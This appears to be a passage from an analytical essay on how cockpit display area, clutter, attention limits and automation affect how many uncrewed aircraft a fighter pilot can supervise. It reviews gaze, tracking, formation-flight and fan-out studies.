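The time a target spent on screen predicted detection fairly well (a correlation of 0.525), but its size in pixels did not. The average target was visible for only 2.6 seconds, so detection probably depended heavily on whether the person was looking at the right video at the right time. This suggests that attention, more than display area, was the limit, at least in this task. The comparison between one and four videos is less informative because the researchers used different footage for each.

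Four of the small videos would cover about half of the F-22's centre screen, but four of the large ones would need more than twice the screen's area. Carretta and colleagues recommend that, if the videos have to be small, someone should confirm each suspected target before reporting it. They warn that this takes time and could cause the operator to miss other targets. When a pilot is deciding whether a UAV may attack, the extra step is surely worth it, because a false alarm could kill the wrong people. A CCA pilot will probably not watch four live videos for hidden vehicles, because the UAVs' own software should do the first search.

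### Larger displays and where people look

If small pictures cause mistakes, a larger screen ought to help. The evidence on this is mixed.

Marsh asked ten officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology to find a small filled square among 20, 40 or 60 other symbols. They used a desktop rig that imitated the viewing angles of the F-16's older screen and of the usable 6-by-6-inch part of its new one. The symbols were the same size on both, so the larger screen spread them farther apart. Finding the square took 0.24 seconds (18%) longer on the larger screen, and deciding that there was no square took 0.63 seconds (24%) longer. Marsh thinks people needed more eye movements to cover the extra area, but did not track their eyes.

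Those percentages imply that, on the smaller screen, people needed about 1.3 seconds to find the square and 2.6 seconds to decide it wasn't there. A supervising pilot will do much of their scanning at the slower speed, because most of the time they are checking that no UAV has a problem.

This experiment put the larger screen at a disadvantage in one respect, because the program that drew the scenes moved any symbol that would have overlapped another. Overlapping symbols are one of the main reasons for wanting more area in a real cockpit, so Marsh measured the drawbacks of a larger screen without much of its benefit.

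In *An Evaluation of Scanning of Integrated Hazard Displays*, Mathard and Wickens (2005) had nineteen pilots watch a display of air traffic and weather for changes in altitude or heading. Enlarging the display did not affect their accuracy or response time, apparently because they widened their scan to match. Pilots who were poor at detecting changes were less likely to look at the edges of the display.

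The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. The pilots were monitoring one continuing scene, so they could learn where things were and spread their glances accordingly. The officers had to search a new scene every time. Supervising UAVs on a fixed map is more like the pilots' task. But whenever the supervising pilot opens another page or changes the scale, they have to search a new arrangement, which is another reason to keep the view stable.

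A larger display may also help with flying. Stelzer and Wickens, in *Pilots Strategically Compensate for Display Enlargements in Surveillance and Flight Control Tasks*, tested 16 pilots in a simple simulation and then made the task more realistic. According to Marsh's summary, pilots strayed less from the flight path with the largest of three displays and corrected more actively with the stick. Shrinking a flight display to make room for UAV information could therefore make the pilot fly less accurately.

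The choice of symbols affects how much display size and the number of items matter. Marsh describes an experiment by Chen, Liao and Yeh in which people looked for an O among Vs or an L among Ts. Display size and the number of letters made little difference to how long people took to find the O, which stands out, but both mattered when they were looking for the L. A UAV with a fault should therefore have a symbol that looks nothing like the others.

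### Layers, pages and the cost of checking

The studies so far changed the size of the display. A designer with a fixed screen has to decide whether to put several kinds of information on one map or on separate ones. In *Displaying multi-domain graphical databases*, Kroft and Wickens (2003) explain that one combined map reduces scanning and can be larger because it doesn't have to share the screen, but it is also more cluttered, and removing the clutter may take extra actions. According to Marsh, people answered questions about the airspace faster and more accurately with the combined display, and these benefits outweighed the disadvantage of clutter.

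Wickens, Kroft and Yeh (2000), in *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, compared five formats in two experiments, one with aviation maps of traffic, weather and terrain, and the other with battlefield maps of troops, roads, rivers and terrain. Participants saw the information overlaid on one map, on separate small maps, on separate large maps, on one map with the relevant layer highlighted, or on a map they could declutter themselves. Response time rose linearly with clutter. Highlighting helped, but the map that participants had to adjust themselves took extra time. That extra time was spent retrieving information, which directly supports the third premise, although answering questions about a map is very different from fighting in an aircraft.

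Researchers are still working out when to overlay data and when to display it separately. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort*, ran two experiments with terrain data and a schematic map, varying the clutter, the distance between the images and what the task required. They point out that overlaying can make it harder both to concentrate on one set of data and to compare two. The best arrangement for UAVs probably also depends on the task. A pilot deciding which UAV should attack a target has to relate positions, fuel and threats, which is easier on one map, but doesn't need a map to diagnose an engine fault.

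Some arithmetic shows how quickly retrieval costs add up. Suppose it takes *r* seconds to open a page, read it and return, and the pilot does this every *τ* seconds. Checking takes up a fraction *r*/*τ* of the pilot's time. If a change occurs at a random moment and the pilot spots it at the next check, the average delay is *τ*/2. Multiplying the two gives

(*r*/*τ*) × (*τ*/2) = *r*/2

The result doesn't depend on how often the pilot checks, because halving the delay means doubling the time spent checking. With an assumed *r* of 3 seconds and a check every 30 seconds, the pilot spends 10% of the time on one page and learns of changes 15 seconds late on average. Four UAVs with a page each would take up 40% of the pilot's time. A designer who puts all four on one page, or cuts the number of steps needed to open it, reduces both the delay and the time spent checking.

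### Dimming instead of hiding

A display can dim less important information instead of removing it. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested this approach in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*. In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and responded to threats. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of those that seemed harmless.

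Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed display than with an ordinary one, and the benefit was especially large for threats further from the centre. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed display. They spot-checked the algorithm's ratings instead of simply believing them, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats.

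This is the best result for any display method considered so far, and probably the most relevant to supervision, because the users were experienced and their task was to watch many aircraft at once. They could easily spot-check the dimmed aircraft because the symbols were still on the display. If the algorithm had removed the symbols, each check would have required an extra step, and the users would probably have checked less often.

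Dimming would probably help less in a fighter, for two reasons. First, a dimmed symbol may be invisible in sunlight, so dimming it would amount to hiding it. Second, a program can judge the threat from an unknown contact partly by its speed and heading, which the ship's sensors measure, but to decide whether a UAV is doing well enough to be dimmed, it relies largely on the UAV's own status reports. A UAV with a broken sensor might not detect the fault.

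### A lost data link outside the view

In a hypothetical case, an F-22 pilot is supervising four UAVs on a map that covers 160 nautical miles. UAV 2 has found what may be two missile launchers, one mile apart. The pilot zooms in until the map covers 32 miles, centred on the launchers, and studies them for 20 seconds. UAV 4, flying at 480 knots 60 miles to the east, is no longer on the map, and its data link fails five seconds after the pilot zooms in.

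| Display choice | First sign of the failure | What the pilot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One dense view, no zooming | Small icon at 5 seconds | Launchers overlap on the map, and the camera picture is small |
| Status on a separate page | When the pilot next opens the page | Continuous view of the UAVs' condition |
| Zoomed map only | 20 seconds at the earliest | Everything more than 16 miles north, south, east or west of the centre |
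| Zoomed map with a status strip | Small icon at 5 seconds | A quarter of the map, and UAV 4's position |
| Zoomed map with a sound after 10 seconds of silence | 15 seconds | An uninterrupted look at the launchers |

With the zoomed map alone, the pilot may not notice the failure even after zooming out. Suppose the software leaves UAV 4's symbol at its last reported position. By the time the pilot zooms out, the aircraft has flown another 2 miles. That is only 2.5 mm on the map, less than half the width of the symbol, so the map looks normal. The symbol has to change to reveal the failure, for example by becoming hollow or showing the age of the last report.

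With the separate page, the pilot could miss a link failure that lasts only ten seconds, because everything would look normal by the time they opened the page. A short history of recent changes would solve this, but it would give the pilot more to read.

The status strip and the dense view both show the failure at once, but the pilot is looking at the launchers and may not notice the icon when it appears at 5 seconds. The mission commanders in the experiment by Jei and colleagues overlooked important changes on four large screens, and the pilot here has far less reason to glance away. An audible alarm doesn't depend on where the pilot is looking, but software detects a lost link mainly by the absence of messages, so it has to wait before raising the alarm. With a two-second wait, every brief dropout produces a warning and pilots may learn to ignore them, while a thirty-second wait may make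 the warning late.

Finding out 15 seconds late matters little if UAV 4 carries on with its task on its own or flies home by an agreed route. It would matter more if the pilot had already decided to send UAV 4 against the launchers, because the order would not reach the aircraft.

The status strip combined with a delayed sound looks like the best of these options. The strip takes up a quarter of the map, but the pilot can inspect a target in detail without losing track of the condition of the other aircraft. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison with fighter pilots and CCA, so this is a judgement based on the timings rather than a finding.

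The third premise is therefore true of closed pages and of the parts of a map left off screen when the pilot zooms in, but it is too strong as a general rule. A pilot can check a dimmed symbol with a glance and can hear a sound without looking at the display. Dimming and sound both ease the shortage of display area, but they rely more on automation because software has to pick out what matters.

### Why pilots began to ask for less

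The pilots testing CCA seem to be making this trade willingly. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) recounts a panel discussion with Helfrich and two other Air Force officers involved in the programme. The panel linked the shift Helfrich has described, from wanting all the data to wanting less, to confidence pilots gained through repetition, especially in virtual environments. Seeing less data also reduced the burden on pilots.

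Nobody has published how many pilots changed their minds, what they gave up or how they performed afterwards. They may have wanted less detail because they had learned when each piece of information matters, as drivers learn when to check the speedometer or mirrors. If so, the pilots made their first requests before they knew what they needed, and designers would have been wrong to fill the screen in response.

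It could also show complacency. Cantwell says pilots build trust when they "see autonomy do what it's supposed to do, over and over". Repeated success is good evidence about common situations but weak evidence about rare ones. After 30 simulated missions without a failure, a pilot will feel very sure, but the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten missions, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated success also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

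A less obvious possibility is that the software improved while the pilots stayed the same. Cantwell reports that the Air Force wants pilots to fly, criticise the software and return the next day to a better version. If the autonomy became more reliable, or its summaries clearer, pilots would have good reason to want less detail, and their earlier demands may have been right for the earlier software.

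It would help to know what information the pilots stopped asking for. Giving up an aircraft's pitch and roll is sensible, but giving up the state of its data link is much riskier, as the case of UAV 4 suggests. It would also help to know whether the pilots still check the automation. The Navy users in the dimming experiment welcomed a simpler display and kept testing the algorithm's ratings, which looks like skill.

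Preference alone is a poor guide, because people can like a display that doesn't help them. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes studied a tool that replays at high speed whatever a person missed while interrupted. They argue that theories of perception give reasons to doubt this intuitively appealing idea.

Testing pilots with UAVs that sometimes fail could show whether they prefer a sparse display out of skill or complacency, but only if the software stayed the same. The Air Force could freeze one version and test the same pilots early and late in their training, with the full display and with the one they preferred. If experienced pilots caught failures as quickly with the sparse display as with the full one, they had learned what to ignore. If they were slower than they had been as beginners, complacency would be the likelier explanation.

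I suspect much of the shift comes from skill, since the pilots began by asking for everything, but that guess is not a sound basis for deleting information from a combat display.

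## How well pilots keep track of several aircraft

The fourth premise of the argument from display area is that supervision depends on the awareness a pilot loses when information doesn't fit on the screen. But a pilot might supervise well without holding much in mind, by looking at the display whenever a question comes up. Or the pilot might lose awareness even with everything in view, in which case a larger screen would not restore it. Testing the second possibility requires a display with plenty of room, which a group in Munich had.

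### A gaze experiment with up to seven UAVs

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) measured how quickly five professional military helicopter pilots could find a particular UAV on a map. The pilots had an average of 2,265 hours in helicopters. They sat in a single-seat attack helicopter simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich but did not fly it during the experiment. The simulator's central touchscreen measured 29.5 by 52 cm, about one and a half times the area of the F-35's entire screen, and had a smaller screen on each side.

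Orders such as "White Attack V9" appeared as text on the right-hand screen. The pilot found the UAV called White on the map, gave it the task and confirmed the order on a timeline. For some tasks, the pilot also had to inspect a target through a sensor and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. The 12 waypoints and 12 targets were arranged like a clock face, so pilots did not have to memorise their positions.

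The pilots began with one UAV, and the researchers gradually added more, up to seven. Each pilot assigned 44 tasks and received eight queries, each an instruction to look at a named UAV. Six cameras tracked the pilot's eyes. The researchers replayed the recordings at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to move from the right-hand screen to the correct UAV. A pilot who remembered where the UAV was could look straight at it instead of searching.

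| UAVs | Responses | Median time | Median absolute deviation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.22 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.24 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.19 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.39 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.30 s | 0.71 s |

The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between a response and the median, and a few very slow responses affect it much less than they affect the standard deviation. There are no results for five UAVs. The table contains 59 responses, although five pilots answering eight queries each would give 40, and the paper does not explain the difference.

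When pilots clearly knew where a UAV was, their gaze jumped to its vicinity within about a tenth of a second. A common mistake was to look first at the wrong UAV, often one the pilot had dealt with recently, and then immediately at the right one. When pilots were less sure, their first glance landed further from the target. One pilot looked near target V6, then at V4, then at a waypoint before finding White.

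### Whether awareness fell beyond two UAVs

Shillig and colleagues expected pilots to be able to keep track of five to seven objects. They conclude that the real capacity is much lower, because performance got worse when the number of UAVs rose from two to three, and that awareness declined further as they added more.

The data are too weak to show that awareness breaks down beyond two UAVs. No difference between any two numbers of UAVs was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.17. The test also assumes the responses are independent, but they all came from the same five people. If awareness had broken down beyond two UAVs, four should have been at least as hard as three, but the median for four was close to the median for two. With only six and seven responses in those conditions, a couple of slow or quick glances could have produced the whole pattern.

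The researchers attribute some very slow responses with two UAVs to inadequate training, and say the change from two to three would be significant without them. That may be right, but the means for six and seven UAVs are also well above the medians, which suggests slow responses there too. Removing them from only one condition would bias the comparison. The evidence for growing variability also depends on which conditions are compared. The standard deviation was 0.66 seconds with two UAVs and 0.71 with seven, so it grew substantially only in comparison with three or four.

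Adding UAVs may have slowed pilots more than the medians suggest, because practice may have made them faster. The number of UAVs rose from two to seven during the session, so pilots had the most experience of the task when they had the most UAVs. Starting half of the pilots with seven UAVs and working down would have helped to separate the two effects.

Even if the medians are right, finding a UAV among seven takes only 0.19 seconds longer than finding one of two. A pilot who looks for a UAV ten times a minute would lose about two seconds a minute, or 3% of their time. The search for White, which wandered, still took only half a second. Opening a page, at the three seconds assumed in the earlier calculation, takes far longer than finding a UAV whose position the pilot has forgotten, provided the map shows all of them.

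This weakens the fourth premise for location, because pilots don't have to remember where each UAV is if they can find it in under a second. The experiment did not test fuel, faults, data links or what each UAV would do next, which take longer to understand than a position. The pilots were also told when to look. In flight, no message prompts the pilot to check a UAV whose sensor has just failed, so a pilot who can find any UAV quickly may still not think of looking.

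A convincing decline on such a large screen would have been important because it would have pointed mostly to problems that a larger screen doesn't fix. The pilots could see the UAVs without opening a page, so slower responses would mostly have meant that they had forgotten where a UAV was or had not been attending to it when it moved. The map could still have contributed, because each extra UAV adds a symbol to search through. A better experiment would keep the number of symbols constant and vary only how many the pilot was responsible for.

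### How many moving objects people can follow

Psychologists have studied a similar task, called multiple object tracking, for decades. In a typical experiment, a person sees 6 to 12 identical discs, a few of which flash to mark them as targets. All the discs move around for several seconds, and the person then has to identify the targets.

In *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026) review this research for designers of moving charts. They put the usual limit at three or four objects when people only need to know which objects are targets, and at one or two when they must also remember which target is which. This is probably because people have to move their attention from one object to the next to update where each one is, and by the time they return to the first, it has moved.

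A supervising pilot needs to know which aircraft is which. If only one of four friendly UAVs on the map carries missiles, for example, the pilot has to know which one it is. The Munich pilots also had to find a UAV by name. They tended to look first at another UAV, which suggests they remembered that there was a UAV in that place but not which one.

The exact limit is uncertain. *Tracking Moving Identities* lists estimates of identity-tracking capacity from zero to about three. Tracking also worsens gradually as targets are added. In *Attentional mechanisms in light training tasks*, accuracy fell from 85% with two targets to 76% with three and 70% with four, while the average response time rose from 940 to 1,204 milliseconds.

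Designers shouldn't copy these limits directly into a cockpit specification, because symbols on a tactical map move very slowly. If the map covers 160 nautical miles, a UAV flying at 480 knots crosses the F-22's centre screen at 0.17 mm per second, or about 0.01 degrees per second when viewed from 86 cm away. The discs in laboratory experiments often move hundreds of times faster. People can follow as many as eight or nine slow objects, but may manage only one at high speeds.

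The pilot's difficulty more likely comes from looking away. After 30 seconds, the UAV's symbol has moved only 5 mm and is easy to find again. After three minutes, it has moved 3 cm and may have swapped places with another. If each symbol has a label, a pilot who forgets which aircraft is which can find the right one with a short search. Labels therefore reduce how much the pilot must remember, but they take up space on the map.

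### Limits in the display and limits in the person

Fast movement, crowded displays and extra targets all cause tracking errors, but apparently for different reasons. In *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026) tried to separate these reasons by recording brain activity while people tracked four discs. The targets flickered at one rate and other discs at another. Each rate produces its own rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, so the researchers could measure how much more strongly the brain responded to the targets than to the other discs.

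In the first experiment, 17 people tracked four of eight discs at three speeds. They identified all four targets in 97% of trials at the slowest speed and 82% at the fastest. In the second, with 41 people, the number of discs rose from 8 to 16 in the same area, and accuracy fell from 86% to 77%. Neither the higher speed nor the added discs weakened the extra response to the targets. But an earlier study from the same group found that the response to each target weakens when people track more targets.

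If this carries over to a cockpit map, adding symbols that the pilot doesn't need to follow would make neighbouring symbols easier to confuse, which a designer could reduce with more space or fewer symbols. Adding UAVs that the pilot must follow would spread attention more thinly, and more space would not fix that. This is the clearest evidence so far that some of the limit comes from the person. However, the participants were mostly students with no other task to do, and the researchers measured brain responses only in trials that people got right. Attention may well have lapsed in the others.

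People vary widely in how many objects they can track. According to *Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task*, aviation recruits in earlier research had estimated limits ranging from two to six objects. Four UAVs might therefore be comfortable for one pilot and too many for another. *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* mentions that radar operators and officer cadets track objects better than untrained people, though good trackers may be more likely to get those jobs.

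Training seems to help. Harris, Wilson and colleagues found a large improvement (an effect size of 0.82) in people who practised a tracking task that adapted to their ability (*Examining the roles of working memory and visual attention*, 2020). Novices in another experiment improved after only three sessions, which makes the practice problem in the Munich study more serious. But tracking practice does not transfer easily to other tasks, so a pilot who gets good at following discs won't necessarily get better at supervising UAVs.

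A single vehicle can be hard to monitor even on very large screens. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff watched a self-driving car or an autonomous drone on three 48-inch monitors. Up to three other vehicles converged on it, and the participants had to report where the hazards were. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. The screens were the same size for both, but hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone and from only eight positions around the car.

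In another condition, the researchers switched the monitors off and gave participants a vest that vibrated to indicate the position of each hazard. People rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the monitors, and their workload did not increase. This does not show that a pilot can supervise UAVs without a screen, because the vest conveyed the only information this task required. Self-ratings also measure confidence as much as knowledge. Still, a cue that directed attention was more useful here than more display area.

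### Formation flying with UAVs to supervise

In the studies described so far, participants could give the display their full attention. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) studied how well fighter pilots fly while also supervising UAVs. They recruited 34 fighter aviators with 400 to 3,200 flight hours at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California. All were qualified wingmen who had not yet begun training to lead strikes.

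The aviators flew in Navy F/A-18 simulators, which had realistic cockpits but did not move. Their main task was to stay in tight formation, with their cockpit about 80 feet from the lead aircraft's. After a warm-up, each flew three five-minute sessions. The first had no other task. In the next two, they also used a targeting pod in one and supervised UAVs in the other, in random order.

The pod, which fighter pilots already use, is an infrared camera under the aircraft. The pilot wrote down a set of coordinates, entered them into the computer, read them back and found a tank with the camera. For the UAV task, the pilot used a tablet on the left side of the canopy to control two reconnaissance UAVs and four armed ones. The pilot dragged a line to send UAVs to one of four sites, looked at their pictures and decided whether each site contained missile launchers. The software always destroyed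 the first two attacking UAVs, so the pilot had to send the others and check the damage.

McMullen and Grass recorded the distance to the lead aircraft every six seconds. They excluded one pilot, who had clearly not followed the instruction to stay close.

| Session | Average distance from the lead | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flying only | 166 ft (51 m) | 75 ft |
| Flying with the targeting pod | 238 ft (73 m) | 100 ft |
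| Flying with UAVs | 281 ft (86 m) | 129 ft |

Pilots flew 43% farther from the lead with the pod and 69% farther with the UAVs. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual pilots' changes shows how consistent the changes were. The resulting effect sizes are large, at about 1.23 for the pod and 0.85 for the UAVs. The UAV value is smaller, despite the greater average distance, because the UAVs affected some pilots much more than others. Still, 31 of the 33 pilots flew farther out with the UAVs than with no extra task.

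The evidence that UAVs are worse than the pod is weaker. The effect size is about 0.40, and only 20 of the 33 pilots flew farther out with the UAVs than with the pod. The average gap was 43 feet, but it would be about 14 feet without three of the pilots. There is no good reason to discard those three, since a real squadron might contain people like them, but a typical pilot in this experiment coped with the UAVs almost as well as with the pod.

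The gap between the tasks could also reflect inexperience or an awkward screen position instead of the demands of supervision. Pilots used the pod regularly but had only just learned the UAV task. The UAV task also required them to look at the tablet on the canopy rail, whereas the pod used the normal cockpit screens. The number of actions probably doesn't explain the gap, because the pod task needed about 47 and the UAV task as few as 36.

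The distances were also difficult to measure. The simulators couldn't export them, so the researchers read them off a replay. Many recordings were noisy, and the researchers smoothed them using a cut-off chosen separately for each session. Their judgement could have influenced the result, although most of the differences were also significant in the raw data. The session without an extra task always came first, but this order is unlikely to explain why pilots did worse later, since practice should have made them better. Fatigue might explain a little of the decline.

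Pilots may have flown farther from the lead on purpose, to reduce the risk of a collision while they looked away. But the distance also became less steady, which is harder to explain as a deliberate choice. McMullen and Grass chose such a tight formation because it would reveal distraction quickly, and they say pilots would not normally fly this mission that way. Supervising CCA from a safe distance, with an autopilot holding the course, would probably disrupt a pilot's flying less.

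The UAVs were shown on a separate tablet, so they took no space from the cockpit displays. The pilots' flying still suffered, because they couldn't watch the lead aircraft and the tablet at the same time. At least in this task, the main limit was how long pilots could look away from the lead aircraft, so a tablet closer to their line of sight might have helped, but a larger one in the same place would probably have done little.

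The results also complicate the fourth premise, that a pilot with too much to follow will supervise badly. About three quarters of the aviators completed the UAV task, and much of the decline in performance was in their flying instead. A test that counted only completed UAV missions would have missed this decline. The pilots' workload ratings were very similar for the pod and the UAVs, so they also revealed little of the difference between the tasks. Pilots with more flight hours were not clearly less distracted.

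### When automation flies the fighter as well

One response is to let software fly the pilot's own aircraft, although the pilot then has to check that software too. Researchers at the University of Iowa have used real aircraft in flight to study how pilots divide their attention in this situation.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots work on a mission management task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. They recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance on the management task. The researchers inferred trust from how often pilots switched the automation off, how much they looked across to check it, and their workload. The setting is far more realistic than a desk because a pilot in real flight has a strong personal interest in whether the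 automation is about to make a mistake.

Checking probably demands more attention at some points in a fight than at others. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify the phases of air combat in which workload rises or falls while automation is flying. Thompson considered factors including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's tasks and the information in the cockpit. A pilot who could easily supervise four UAVs may have little attention for them a minute later, when the pilot and an opponent are closing on each other. A limit on the number of UAVs based on average workload would then be too high for the busiest phases of combat.

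In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system for improving how pilots divide their attention. The participants did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. With the system, their task performance and trust increased and their workload fell. Attention cues also improved performance in the command-centre experiment by Jei and colleagues.

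The increase in trust is harder to interpret than the increase in performance. A pilot who trusts the automation more may check it less and have more time for the UAVs, but that is an improvement only if the automation is reliable enough to justify the extra trust. Highland and colleagues could measure signs of trust as the flight went on, but left it to later research to determine whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

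## How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

A UAV might need 15 seconds of the pilot's attention every ten minutes on a quiet radar patrol, but every 30 seconds when attacking a defended target. A pilot with time for a dozen patrolling UAVs could therefore struggle with two that are attacking, even with the same cockpit, screens and software.

NASA researchers tried to work out how many aircraft a supervisor on the ground can monitor. One of them, Michael Politowicz, told Aerospace America that the question was much harder than they had realised, because the answer for one type of operation doesn't necessarily hold for another. Operators who looked at static mock-ups of a display for ten vehicles worried about the amount of information on it. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. They relied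 on operators' opinions of the display rather than on how well anyone used it, but their warning against extrapolating from small numbers seems sensible.

### Fan-out

The usual starting point is fan-out, an estimate of how many vehicles one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person then takes to get it back on track. Fan-out is

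*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

While one vehicle works unattended for *NT* seconds, the person has time to deal with *NT*/*IT* others. The 1 is the vehicle itself.

Olsen and Goodrich were writing about ground robots, but the formula suits any vehicles that work alone between instructions. They divide the interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, finding out its situation, planning what it should do and entering the command. They think finding out the robot's situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. In a cockpit, that step depends heavily on the display.

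Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by placing a simulated robot at random in a simple world and timing how long it made progress by itself. The values were too high because real users intervened sooner. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it only short, easy goals because they didn't trust it. A manufacturer's figure for how long a CCA can operate unaided could be too high for the same reason.

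The basic formula also assumes that help arrives the moment a vehicle needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A UAV may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many UAVs someone can actually control.

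The revised formula treats a second of waiting like a second of interaction, although a UAV that waits unnoticed takes up none of the operator's time. Counting waiting time this way is better understood as a penalty for idle UAVs. If an operator supervises four UAVs, and each works for 60 seconds, waits for 25 and then needs 15 seconds of help, only 2.4 of them are working on average.

### The cost of finding the right page

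Suppose each UAV can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If the information the pilot needs is not on the current view, and finding the right page and regaining context adds 10 seconds to every interaction, fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4.

Both figures assume a supervisor with nothing else to do. Each UAV takes up *IT* seconds out of every *NT* + *IT*, so a pilot who can spare a fraction *α* of their time for UAVs can supervise

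*N* = *α*(*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*

With *α* = 0.5, the pilot has 30 seconds a minute to spare. Each UAV takes 12 of those seconds, or almost 18 including the search for the page, so the limits are 2.5 and 1.7 UAVs. This adjustment for flying does not come from Olsen and Goodrich or from Cummings and Mitchell. It applies the limit *T*/*t* from the argument about display area.

The example also allows a rough comparison of display, attention and automation as limits:

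| Change to the worst case | UAVs |
|---|---|
| None (*NT* 60 s, *IT* 25 s, *α* 0.5) | 1.70 |
| Better display removes the 10-second search | 2.50 |
| Pilot spares three quarters of their time | 2.55 |
| Better automation doubles neglect time to 120 s | 2.90 |

All three changes help by similar amounts here, but the display offers the least room for further improvement. It can save at most the 10 seconds, whereas neglect time could keep growing as the automation improves. However, Olsen and Goodrich caution that the two times are linked. A more capable robot may need longer instructions, which can cancel out the gain.

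The 10-second figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for simple cases. Pilots in the Munich gaze experiment found a named UAV on a map in under a second, so opening a page and understanding it would have to take up nearly all of the 10 seconds.

### When several UAVs need help at once

With a fan-out of 5 and five UAVs, the operator is busy every second, and the calculation works only if no two UAVs need help at the same time. In practice, two sometimes will. A standard queueing model, devised for one mechanic looking after several machines, gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay. The table assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions), that *NT* averages 60 seconds and that the operator does nothing else.

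| UAVs | Operator busy, *IT* = 15 s | Average wait | Operator busy, *IT* = 25 s | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 3 s | 54% | 7 s |
| 3 | 55% | 7 s | 73% | 18 s |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s | 86% | 31 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s | 94% | 48 s |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, the limit is four UAVs with 15-second interactions, and two or barely three with 25-second ones. The 10-second search more than doubles the wait for every number of UAVs in the table, because each UAV in the queue also has to wait for the searches ahead of it.

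UAVs also differ in how much attention they need. For a mixed group, the pilot can add up the share of time that each UAV takes, *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*), and compare the total with *α*. The patrolling UAV described earlier, with a neglect time of ten minutes, takes 2.4% of the pilot's time, and the attacking one takes 33%. Three on patrol and one attacking take 41%, which a pilot with half their time free can manage. If a second UAV joins the attack, the total jumps to 72%. The pilot is then overloaded with the same four aircraft. (UAVs that work as a team change the sum again, because one order can serve several of them.)

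Crandall (2009) describes neglect time and interaction time as valuable but insufficient on their own. They don't account for mistakes, so an operator who quickly gives the wrong order has a short interaction time and therefore a high fan-out. The original formula also leaves out situation awareness, and the version with waiting times includes only one effect of losing it, the delay before the operator notices a problem.

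### Four UAVs with increasing help

The waiting-time data came from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) asked 12 people to supervise four simulated UAVs attacking air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some flying experience, averaging 120 hours. The participants used two 21-inch screens, one for the map and one for schedules and status, which together had more than twice the area of the F-22's main displays. They had no aircraft of their own to fly.

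Each person used one of four versions of the software:

| Version | Help with the schedule |
|---|---|
| Manual | Tables of targets and times |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Timeline that also highlighted busy periods and suggested postponing targets |
| Super active | Timeline, plus software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

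Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13. In the harder session, people using the super active version scored best and people using the active version scored worst. Seeing busy periods highlighted led the active group to try to perfect the schedule for all four UAVs. They kept requesting postponements, often until the last possible moment, while other UAVs needed attention.

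Some people using the passive and active versions watched the timeline so closely that they flew UAVs through threats marked on the map beside it. The threats were already in full view, so a larger screen would not have helped. They failed to pay attention to the map, a problem the display's design made worse.

The UAVs waited an average of 264 seconds per session because the operator hadn't noticed they needed help, 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them and 35 seconds in a queue. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into their formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the super active version and by as much as 67% with the others.

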